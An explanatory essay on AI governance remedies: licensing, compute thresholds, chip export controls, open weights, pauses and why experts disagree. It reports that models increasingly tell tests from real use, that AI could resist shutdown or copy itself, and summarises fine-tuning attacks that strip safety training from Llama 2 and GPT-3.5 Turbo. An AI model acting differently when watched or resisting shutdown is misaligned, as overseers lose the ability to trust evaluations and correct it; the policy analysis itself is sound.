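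The agency could then fine the developer, forbid further releases until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Anthropic also offers legislators ways to limit this power, such as requiring the agency to sue instead of issuing orders and barring it from acting on its own opinion of the risk.

Under this framework, a developer can sell a model unless the agency acts to stop it, whereas Altman's 2023 proposal would keep the model off the market until the agency approved it. This difference matters most when an agency is slow or understaffed.

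| Step | Altman, 2023 | OpenAI's blueprint, 2026 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A threshold of capabilities, with no figure | A frontier tier, with no defined threshold | More than 10^25 training operations, and either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending |
| Application | Licence or registration | Submission to CAISI before release | None, but regular public risk reports |
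| Tests | Internal and external | By CAISI, with a deadline | By the developer and an independent evaluator |
| Permission | Needed for development and release | Not needed | Not needed, but an agency or court can forbid releases |
| Withdrawal | The agency can revoke the licence | Developers are liable for severe harms | An agency or court can restrict models in use |

Most legislators have preferred even weaker rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares state bills up to June 2026 and reports that the strictest failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

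### Capture, expertise and missing standards

The oldest objection to licensing is that it protects the companies that already have licences. Compliance is expensive, and Khan compares the required audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier. The weight of this objection depends on the threshold. Under Anthropic's numbers, the expense hardly matters, because a company that spends $1 billion a year on research can pay an evaluator.

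Large companies could also shape the tests. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its methods together with the companies it evaluates. Khan warns that an agency that keeps revising its standards stays open to influence from whoever understands the technology best. A high threshold does not prevent this, because the influential companies are well above it. Public consultation before each change and written reasons for it would help. Federal agencies normally must provide both when they make binding rules, but the blueprint does not include them.

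Companies might also look for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators for rigour and assign the best ones to developers at random.

Many sceptics doubt that regulators know enough to do the job. Amodei takes this seriously and describes a similar problem with Anthropic's own voluntary policy. When a company fixes a list of safety requirements in advance, requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the effort, while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. A company can revise its policy much faster than a legislature can amend a law. He had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that never became law, for the same reason.

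The US government has some relevant expertise, such as classified intelligence and specialists in biological and nuclear weapons. According to Khan, it lacks access to the models, the latest testing methods and the people who know how to use them, but could acquire all of these. With only about five frontier companies to examine, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. So this objection is mostly about how long the government would need to acquire what it lacks, which is a problem for anyone who expects the danger within two years.

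The lack of standards is harder to fix with money and staff. OpenAI's blueprint covers loss of control and recursive self-improvement, but there is no accepted way to measure either. Several of the blueprint's duties also depend on the term "severe risk", which it never defines. Khan points to a 2022 law that required companies to report serious cyberattacks. Although cyberattacks are far better understood than rogue AI, four years later the government had not settled which incidents count.

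The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so even a good test can give the wrong answer. Suppose a law required proof that a model could not escape human control. If no such proof exists, a strict agency would refuse every application, which would amount to a pause, while a lenient agency would accept whatever evidence the companies had. Two legislators could therefore vote for the same licensing bill, one expecting a pause and the other expecting development to continue.

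### Why governments can track chips

Licensing only works if the agency can detect large training runs, since developers could otherwise train in secret. Chips are the easiest thing to look for, because frontier developers need hundreds of thousands of advanced ones in one place, along with the power to run them. Trained models and better algorithms are harder to track because anyone can copy them onto a disk.

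The supply chain for advanced chips is also very narrow, as Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of the leading chips that American companies design. A few governments acting together can therefore decide who gets these chips.

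Ownership of large AI clusters is also concentrated. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large AI clusters and China about 15%. It also describes proposals for chips with built-in controls that could record training runs, confirm the chip's location or block its use in large unapproved jobs. Older chips would lack these controls, and using chips to monitor their owners raises civil liberties concerns.

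Tracking is far from perfect. Gomes notes that in December 2025 the US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips by falsifying shipping papers.

### What a threshold of 10^26 operations means

Legislators often use the computation that goes into training a model as a trigger. It is a count of arithmetic operations, which engineers call FLOP. A common rule of thumb is that a model needs about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) in its training data. It uses two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. So:

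training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations. Doubling both the parameters and the data quadruples the total to 2.4 × 10^26.

The original model falls between the two best-known thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later rescinded, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. California's SB 53, a transparency law, also uses 10^26. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called that figure "an acceptable starting point" but warned that the law might miss some powerful models. Anthropic's own 2026 framework uses 10^25.

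An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, performs about 10^15 operations per second at best, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 30,000 chips need a little over three months to reach 10^26 operations, and a run of that size is hard to hide. If the smuggled chips sold for about $30,000 each, there were roughly 5,000 of them, enough to reach 10^25 operations in two months but 10^26 only after nineteen.

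The main advantage of such a threshold is that a developer and an inspector can both calculate it before training starts, but the amount of computation is a poor measure of danger. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) recommends using computation only as a minimum test, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less of it. If efficiency doubled every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in a little over three years. A law that kept the old threshold would then miss models just as dangerous as the ones it was written for. Legislators could lower the threshold, but it would then cover many harmless models too. Anthropic expects that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

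Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from work done after the initial training, such as refining a model for particular tasks or letting it compute for longer before it answers. If two companies ran the same model, the one that used more computing power per answer could get much better results, even though the training totals would be identical. A developer can also train a small model to imitate a large one, a method called *distillation*, and much of the computing power used to train the large model will not appear in the small model's total.

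Thresholds still have some use. Bengio and colleagues add that larger initial training runs still produce better models, so a threshold can catch the first model to reach a dangerous ability. It is much worse at catching later models that reach the same ability with less compute.

### What export controls are for

A threshold can apply to every developer in a country, but the US restrictions on selling chips to China are meant to keep one rival behind. The government broadened them considerably in October 2022. Chhabra told senators that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

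Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it tightened its controls and stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models. Anthropic cites estimates that Huawei's chips will provide only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

The paper also argues for a lead on safety grounds. When two countries are level, companies in both feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to pass rules that might slow their own side. A comfortable lead would relieve some of this pressure. But it makes people safer only if the leader uses part of it to proceed more carefully, and export controls don't require American companies to do so.

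The evidence that the controls work is mixed. Anthropic estimates that American models were "at least several months ahead" in May 2026, a small gap given the large difference in chips. It blames smuggling, loopholes and distillation, and notes that executives at top Chinese AI companies call the chip shortage a chief constraint. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its capable R1 model in January 2025 despite the restrictions, and Gomes concludes that controls alone can't prevent such models from appearing. Anthropic and Gomes could both be right, since controls can slow Chinese companies without stopping them. Anthropic's estimates should be treated with some care, because it competes with the companies that the controls hold back.

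### Why nobody can recall open weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban a customer, repair a fault or switch the model off. It loses these powers over any copy someone else has downloaded. Bengio and colleagues note that a hosting site such as Hugging Face can remove a model's page, which stops casual users. A determined person can still find a copy elsewhere. The company can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

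Removing the safeguards is also fairly easy. Developers usually train a model on an enormous amount of text before teaching it to refuse harmful requests. This later training changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Anyone who has the weights can largely remove the refusals by training the model further (*fine-tuning* it) on examples in which it complies. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues did this to a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Yang and colleagues needed only about a hundred examples for a similar attack. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that people can even remove the safeguards by accident when they adapt a model for an innocent purpose.

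A safety test of the original model therefore provides little evidence about the versions that strangers make from it. Licence terms do not help much either. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models even though the terms forbade it.

Gomes replies that closed models have the same fault. Qi and colleagues broke the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service, with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. This is a good argument against a law that regulates downloads and ignores fine-tuning services, but a weaker one for publishing frontier weights, because OpenAI can detect such a customer and cut them off.

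Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a more promising defence, because there is then less for an attacker to unlock. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences developers add later, although it may remove useful abilities too. OpenAI used some of these newer defences on gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. It then fine-tuned the models as an attacker would, and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability. Filtering seems better suited to biology than to hacking, because a developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses but can hardly omit programming.

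### The case for openness

Advocates of open weights can accept all of this and still think restriction is more dangerous. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so very few organisations can do it. If those organisations also keep the weights, everyone else depends on their prices, rules and governments. Gomes argues that downloading a model is one of the few ways poorer countries can have AI they control. They can adapt it to their own languages and keep sensitive data at home. People who mainly fear concentration of power can therefore see releasing the weights as a way to reduce the danger.

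Openness also lets outside researchers examine a model in detail without its developer's permission and publish results that the developer would rather not see. Bengio and colleagues agree that this makes someone more likely to find a serious flaw, but they add that it isn't guaranteed.

Defenders benefit in a similar way, since a hospital or a small company could use an open model to look for weaknesses in its own software without sending the code to anyone. But a closed release can favour defenders even more. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, and the makers of Firefox used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If Anthropic had published the weights, attackers would have had the model on the same day. On the other hand, a private company chose which defenders got access, and the rest had to wait.

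Gomes's main argument is that a ban would move the risk elsewhere. People who can't get a model legally may turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or unofficial copies, where nobody can supervise them. The smuggling case supports this. A survey also found that 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools, but this is weaker evidence because an office worker who uses a banned chatbot is very different from a terrorist looking for a model without safeguards.

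Both sides often discuss *marginal risk*, the danger that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other technology. A 2024 US government report on open weights, summarised by Toh and Jain, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but that the government should prepare to act as models improved. Marginal risk is a sensible test for a single release, but it can miss danger that builds up over many. If each new open model were 5% more dangerous than the last, every release would look acceptable, but after fifteen of them the danger would have doubled.

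The papers for and against open weights agree more than the slogans about open and closed AI suggest. Toh and Jain oppose publishing frontier weights, but they want weaker models for teaching to be as open as possible, with registration and monitoring for models in between. Özcan and colleagues would let a developer publish any model once there is credible evidence that it can control the risks. Gomes supports safety tests before release and wants chips that can verify how people use a model, overseen by an international body somewhat like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. The papers still disagree about frontier models, which matter most for catastrophic risk.

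### Who holds which position

The companies' positions follow their businesses fairly closely. Toh and Jain place Anthropic and OpenAI on the closed side, and Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face on the open side. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models. Nvidia sells the chips people need to run their own models, and Hugging Face hosts open models for download. These business interests don't make any of the companies' arguments wrong, but they make a company's stated view weak evidence of what it thinks about the danger.

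The division is not clean either. OpenAI has released gpt-oss, though it keeps its best models closed. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba became known for strong open models. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best open models in early 2026 were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Anthropic thinks Chinese companies are starting to keep their best work to themselves.

Anthropic has the most restrictive positions among the large American developers discussed here. It wants tighter chip controls and a government that can block releases, and it criticises Chinese companies for publishing the weights of models that could help with weapons. OpenAI accepts compulsory tests but not a government veto over releases. The White House has gone less far than either company. Khan describes its June 2026 executive order as focused on voluntary checks before release, and in 2025 a senior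 White House adviser spoke in favour of American leadership in open models.

### How the remedies defeat one another

**Open release and recall.** Amodei wants the government to be able to reverse a release, which is possible only while the developer controls the model. If an agency approved open weights and found a danger a month later, it could fine the developer but not get the model back. It would therefore have to be much surer that a model was safe before approving an open release than a closed one. It would also have to test the versions an attacker could make, and until safeguards survive fine-tuning, few dangerous models would pass. A licence that relies on recall is thus close to a ban on open frontier weights, even if the law never mentions them. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, already counts making a model available for copying or modification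 as deploying it.

An American licensing requirement also does not bind developers in China. If an American agency refused to license a model and a Chinese company then published the weights of an equally capable one, anyone could download them. Supporters of licensing can answer that the most dangerous models still appear first at a few American companies, so even a delay of several months gives defenders time to prepare.

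**Licensing and concentrated power.** Licensing lets an agency decide who may build powerful AI, and leaves the technology with a handful of approved companies. People who want open weights because they fear concentrated power would have to accept more of it. Amodei shares part of this fear, writing that AI may soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. He proposes limiting the agency to four risks, forbidding political favouritism, and letting governments and companies check each other. This will not reassure people who trust neither, because both would still have models that nobody else could have.

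A high threshold reduces the conflict, since anyone could still publish models below it. This works as long as those models are not dangerous, but better algorithms make them more dangerous every year. Chips with built-in controls, which Gomes prefers, would let people share weights freely while limiting how they could be used on a large scale. Someone would still have to hold the keys to those controls, so this approach would also concentrate power, though perhaps in an international body instead of a few companies.

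**Chip controls and a joint pause.** Compute controls could help a pause a great deal, because inspectors who know where the chips are can check whether training has stopped. But controls aimed at China might make a pause harder to agree on, because a pause would keep China behind the country that had cut off its chips. Anthropic believes that talks with China about safety have the best prospects when the United States is far ahead. That may be true of some agreements, since a country that is losing a race has more reason to want to limit the race.

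China might ask for chips in return for its consent. Amodei's plan leaves some room for this, because he wants democracies to share chips within a coalition and gradually admit other countries that meet its standards. But those standards include giving up AI-powered repression, which is much more than a pause requires and which China's leaders are unlikely to accept. He also writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. This warning makes winning look more valuable in both Beijing and Washington, and in the KU Leuven model, placing a higher value on winning made agreement harder.

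Export controls may also make a pause harder to verify, because they encourage China to build its own chips outside the supply chain that the United States and its allies can monitor. Anthropic replies that China started its large chip programmes years before the controls and has made little progress on the most difficult parts. Smuggling is harder to dismiss, because buyers who used false papers to get chips have a strong reason to keep hiding them, and inspectors counting chips for a treaty would need to find them.

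## Why people who accept the same danger choose different remedies

Two people can agree on how dangerous AI would be under each policy and still want opposite policies. The result of a pause or a law depends on how everyone else responds, and the two may expect different responses.

### When a pause is worth attempting

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15% if careful developers continue alongside everyone else. If everyone kept to a pause, the risk would fall to 5%. If only the careful developers stopped, it would rise to 30%, because reckless developers would reach dangerous AI first.

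Let p be the chance that everyone keeps the pause. The risk from attempting one is then:

5% × p + 30% × (1 − p) = 30% − 25% × p

Two people who both want the lowest possible risk from AI might agree that it is 15% if nobody attempts a pause, 5% if an attempt succeeds, and 30% if an attempt fails. On those figures, attempting a pause lowers the risk only if the chance of success is above 60%. If one of them thinks the chance is 80%, they expect an attempt to lower the risk to 10% and should campaign for it. If the other thinks the chance is 40%, they expect an attempt to raise the risk to 20% and should oppose it.

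The threshold moves a long way when the other numbers change. In general it is:

(risk if only the careful stop − risk if all continue) ÷ (risk if only the careful stop − risk if everyone pauses)

Someone who thinks careful work hardly helps might put the risk of continuing at 28% instead of 15%. That lowers the threshold to 8%, so that person should attempt a pause even though it will probably fail. If better inspection let the careful developers discover cheating quickly and start again, a failed pause might carry a risk of 18% instead of 30%, and the original threshold of 60% would fall to about 23%.

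Few people have a precise figure for p, though. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes much more from ignorance than from randomness. It compares this to a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on up to three others. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six. If someone's estimate of p is equally vague, from 17% to 67%, the 60% threshold lies inside the range and they can't use the formula to decide what to do.

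### The beliefs that supply the numbers

The most direct evidence on how people arrive at such judgements comes from *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), a set of 17 interviews from the research organisation FAR AI. Between March 2023 and February 2024, McLean asked AI safety experts what could go wrong and what to do about it. McLean chose them for their seniority, their varied opinions and backgrounds, and partly because they were easy to reach, so they do not represent the whole field. Nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential organisation that several interviewees criticised. Everyone McLean approached took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. This would bias a poll about the danger, but it is useful here because the interviewees disagree about remedies despite partly agreeing about the danger.

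People who accept the danger choose different remedies partly because they disagree about how hard alignment is. Ben Cottier wanted researchers to have time to try many approaches. He expected them to find a safe way to build human-level AI eventually, but he was not optimistic about finding good alignment strategies. Alex Turner would also have preferred slower progress, but he rejected a pause because he thought the technical arguments for it were baseless. He said that language models usually do what people mean, and that if an AI ever took over, it would be because a human had asked it to. If Turner is right, extra years of alignment research would achieve little, and it matters more who instructs the AI.

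Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of extinction from AI, has supported opposite approaches to AI at different times. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* quotes him in 1998 as wanting to reach the singularity (the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence) as fast as possible. He then tried to work out how to design a benevolent AI, never found an answer that satisfied him, and now wants development stopped. His case suggests that a change of mind about alignment can reverse someone's choice of remedy.

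People who accept the same danger disagree about how fast it will arrive. Krueger, who called for a moratorium in 2026, told McLean that the world could plausibly go from more or less normal to "superhuman AI systems running amok" in less than a month. The researcher Ajeya Cotra expected that transition to take between several months and a couple of years. A pause that begins only when danger is close might work on Cotra's timetable, but on Krueger's there might be no time to call one, which is a reason to stop early.

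**Whether rivals would stop.** Cottier conceded that regulation might slow careful countries and let a reckless one build human-level AI first. Krueger thought humanity was very bad at global coordination and pointed out that decades of scientific consensus on climate change had not produced effective joint action. He also wants an international moratorium, and the worked example shows how someone could consistently hold both views. If continuing is almost as dangerous as a failed pause, a pause is worth trying even if it has only a small chance of success.

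People who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about whether governments or companies deserve more trust. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, thought people in AI safety had relied too much on clever private deals, such as helping to found OpenAI and Anthropic in the hope that these companies would voluntarily build AI safely. She would rather inform the public, who could then press governments to act, and she wanted governments to have emergency powers to shut down data centres running a rogue model. Jamie Bernardi said that many in the movement had long neglected policy partly because they distrusted governments. Someone with that distrust would see the emergency powers Elmore wants as another danger.

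**People disagree about whether loss of control or concentrated power is worse.** Belrose, who opposed any pause in the 2023 debate, told McLean she saw roughly a 1% chance of an AI takeover and about a 5% chance that AI would lock in extreme inequality of wealth and power. She therefore wanted more open-source AI, so that everyone could have their own system, and did not think the risk of terrorism outweighed this benefit. She also said open models might even slow progress by taking revenue that companies like OpenAI would otherwise spend on research. Someone who shared her dislike of inequality but reversed her two estimates could still want to keep model weights private.

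The interviewees disagreed about all the main remedies. Seven emphasised regulation, most often compulsory safety tests before release, while two said they were not enthusiastic about it. Three wanted to slow AI development in some way. Three thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake, and one supported a pause. Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed. Daniel Filan said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

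The interviews are good evidence that people who take the danger seriously choose different remedies for reasons they can explain. They can't be used to measure how common each remedy or reason is, because the topics varied between interviews and someone who did not mention a pause may still have had a view on it. They also predate the events of 2026.

Hubinger criticised Conjecture, an AI company, for opposing responsible scaling policies as too weak. Both sides in such a dispute want developers restrained, but they may disagree about whether a modest promise leads to stronger rules or takes their place.

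### How closely views of the danger predict remedies

A larger survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), gives some idea of how these beliefs fit together. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field got answers from 111 AI experts, about a tenth of the 1,090 people contacted. Most of those contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and two-thirds of the respondents were academics.

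About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, so at least about a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both. Such mild concern may not be enough to make someone support a remedy that requires sacrifices.

The answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always switch off one that behaved badly. Others saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

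Field also asked when humanity should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), with options from never to as fast as possible. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at STEM research than the best human scientists. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided. Respondents also rated the claim that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. The average rating was 3.4 among those who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who wanted it never to be built.

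The survey links a belief about control to a preferred pace of AI development, but not to a particular remedy. Someone who answers "not soon" might want a pause, a strict licensing law or tighter chip controls. They might even work at Anthropic because they think nobody else will wait. The sample included at most about ten safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that funded the survey, so it is weak evidence of how safety researchers differ from one another.

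Field suspects that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and gather resources. People who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it.

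To test whether reading changes people's views, Field randomly gave respondents one of four short passages. Three were warnings about advanced technology and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. None clearly changed respondents' views. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of what education could do, but the result gives little reason to expect that disagreement will disappear once everyone has heard the arguments.

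### Forecasts, causes and values

Research might narrow the disagreement if it comes from different predictions, but people may have to bargain if it comes from different values. In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first released in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong tried to measure how much each contributes by breaking arguments from 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. The podcast features long interviews with many prominent people in AI.

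Language models summarised what each guest said about AI's risks, then identified each conclusion and the premises behind it, including unstated ones. They labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. They then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for premises that could not both be true. They counted a disagreement as a root if it would remain after the others were resolved.

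On existential risk, 7,526 pairs of arguments had conclusions that contradicted each other. Most of the root disagreements were about how things work or what will happen:

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks good AI systems will contain bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, and that there would be no second chance after a failure.

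Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, which suggests the extraction was reliable. This review didn't cover how the models later classified the disagreements.

The bigger limitation is that the study compares people who are optimistic about the danger with people who are pessimistic about it. Cottier and Krueger would probably both count as pessimists, so the method would never compare them. The 11% figure for values therefore can't be applied to disagreements about remedies, where values may matter more. In the same study's analysis of jobs, Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs but disagree about whether this calls for urgent action, and two of their four root disagreements are about values. This is only one pair, and the subject is employment, but their disagreement is closer to one between people who accept a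 danger and argue about the response.

In an experiment where opponents talked to each other, their disagreement also seemed to come more from different predictions than from different morals. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people spent eight weeks in 2023 looking for the sources of their disagreement. Half were experts worried about AI. The sceptical half were mostly *superforecasters*, people with excellent records at predicting world events. They read background material, talked on video calls and tried to identify events that could happen before 2030 and would change their minds.

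The median worried participant's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the median sceptic's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the disagreement. An earlier tournament, reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), gave specialists and superforecasters four months and incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side moved much then either.

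One of the best questions the 22 participants found for narrowing their disagreement was whether evaluators would report, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. Much of the disagreement was about the longer term. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. But the two groups gave fairly close estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

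For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues mainly asked participants for forecasts and did not have them choose between remedies. But participants disagreed partly because they had different expectations of how well society would respond to the danger. The full report notes that six of the worried participants lowered their estimates during the project. Three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

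A person's probability of catastrophe therefore includes a guess about remedies. Of two people who say 15%, one may think alignment is extremely hard but expect governments to step in, while the other may think alignment is manageable but expect companies to cut corners. They seem to agree about the danger but disagree about most of what matters for choosing a remedy.

People who give very different probabilities can also want the same response. One sceptic in the project wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying is 1% or 25%, because both were "too damn high". This reasoning makes sense for a remedy that is worth its drawbacks even at 1%, such as compulsory safety tests. It is harder to defend for an indefinite pause, which would delay many benefits.

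### Jobs, money and loyalty

People may also choose the remedy that suits their employer, funder or friends and find reasons for it afterwards. Three of McLean's interviewees thought the AI safety community was too close to the leading companies. Researchers at these companies may want their employer to reach human-level AI first, and contracts limit what some of them can say about a former employer, in some cases for life.

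People close to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, tend to see Anthropic as the careful company that might prevent a disaster, while people close to Yudkowsky are more likely to call it hypocritical. Justen describes several ties between the funder and the company. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. The head of Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, and his family's stake is now worth more than $500 million, though he reportedly moved it to a separate non-profit in 2025.

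Justen, who discloses working for an organisation that Coefficient Giving supports, doesn't claim that these ties cause anyone's opinion. It would be hard to tell whether they do. People who believe that careful developers should lead are more likely to apply to Anthropic, and people who think the company makes the race worse will stay away, so employer and opinion would be correlated even if a salary had never changed anyone's mind.

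People who act against their own interests, as Coxon did when he gave up his equity, provide better evidence. But the employee who was too afraid for their career to sign the 2025 statement on superintelligence kept the same belief and just wouldn't state it publicly. Such silence still matters for collective action, because legislators and colleagues can only respond to the views they hear.

Political loyalty is also difficult to separate from belief. Justen notes that almost everyone in Washington wants to beat China, and that people use this goal to justify opposite policies. Safety advocates want to deny China advanced chips, while some of Trump's allies in the technology industry want to sell chips widely so that other countries depend on American technology. Some of them may have chosen the policy first, but they may also honestly disagree about what export controls achieve. Party membership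 is a poor guide to people's positions on AI, since Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren both opposed a 2025 attempt to stop states regulating it.

Loyalty to a circle of thinkers may influence people more than political party does. Four of McLean's interviewees worried that people in AI safety defer too much to a few leading figures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its members' peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that people take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, but they could not rule out conformity.

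Interests seem to explain companies' positions, such as their views on open weights, better than they explain individual researchers' positions. It is hard to see what financial interest would lead Cottier to want more time and Turner to reject a pause. None of these four studies followed people as they changed jobs or funders, which would be a much better test of whether money changes opinions.

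### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Koçak and colleagues argue that new evidence can change forecasts and research can narrow disagreements about causes, but that people with different values have to negotiate or find a new way to frame the issue. Some of the beliefs behind the choice of remedy are much easier to test than others.

The easiest question to test is probably whether rivals would keep to a pause, because governments could start small. For example, the United States and China could stop training at a few data centres for a month and let each other's inspectors in. The trial would show whether inspectors can catch cheating in time and give both people in the worked example a reason to revise their estimates. Even a successful trial would not prove that a five-year pause would hold, because the temptation to cheat would be much greater then.

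Alignment is harder to test, because people interpret the same result differently. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that if an AI resisted being shut down, someone who already feared AI would imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic would expect a harmless technicality. The two groups also wanted different evidence, so an experiment that convinced one might not convince the other. The sceptics would respond most to lethal technologies and to AI systems that visibly sought power, and the worried group to results in alignment research.

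People will eventually learn whose forecasts about timing were right, but possibly too late to act on them. If dangerous systems appear within two years, there may be no time by then to set up a licensing agency.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone made the same predictions. Suppose someone in the worked example thinks that delaying medicines and other benefits is as bad as adding three percentage points of catastrophe risk, and that a pause would cause this delay whether or not it held. To support a pause, they would need the chance of everyone keeping it to be above 72% instead of 60%. No experiment could show that three points is the wrong number. Similarly, evidence might show whether a lasting dictatorship is more likely than extinction, but not how much worse one is than the other.

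People also disagree about whether AI's danger or its safety has to be proved. Elmore told McLean that unless she knows AI cannot cause problems, she assumes it can, and she finds that unacceptable. Many of the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project wanted real demonstrations before they would take a theoretical danger seriously. Until there is conclusive evidence, Elmore's rule favours stopping, while the sceptics' rule favours going on.

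Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements now mostly about forecasts and causes could harden into conflicts over identity and values. Evidence that might have changed people's minds earlier may then no longer do so.

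## How a majority for action can vote down every option

Disagreement over remedies can block action only when people must vote or consent. The outcome then depends on whether each person prefers a rival's remedy to no remedy.

### Three groups and four options

Imagine a legislature with three groups of equal size, all of which accept that AI is dangerous. One group wants a pause, another wants licensing, and the third wants public support for safety-focused labs. Each group would like its own remedy best, but would rather keep the status quo than accept either of the others:

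| Rank | Pause group | Licensing group | Labs group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pause | Licensing | Support for labs |
| 2 | Status quo | Status quo | Status quo |
| 3 | Licensing | Support for labs | Pause |
| 4 | Support for labs | Pause | Licensing |

If the legislature votes yes or no on each remedy, one group votes for it and two vote against. All three remedies fail by two to one, although every member wanted something to pass.

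If the status quo moved to the bottom of each column and nothing else changed, the groups would disagree about the best remedy as much as before, but any remedy would beat the status quo unanimously. The deadlock therefore came from the belief that a rival remedy is worse than doing nothing.

The deadlock is also fairly fragile. It holds only if each of the three groups rejects both rival remedies, and reversing any one of those six rejections would let a remedy pass. For example, if the licensing group decided that a pause was better than nothing, the pause would pass by two to one.

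People who believe AI is dangerous can have good reason to reject a remedy that others favor. Someone who expects a pause to fail, and thinks a failed pause would raise the risk of catastrophe, should vote against it because they want to lower that risk.

### Cycles and control of the agenda

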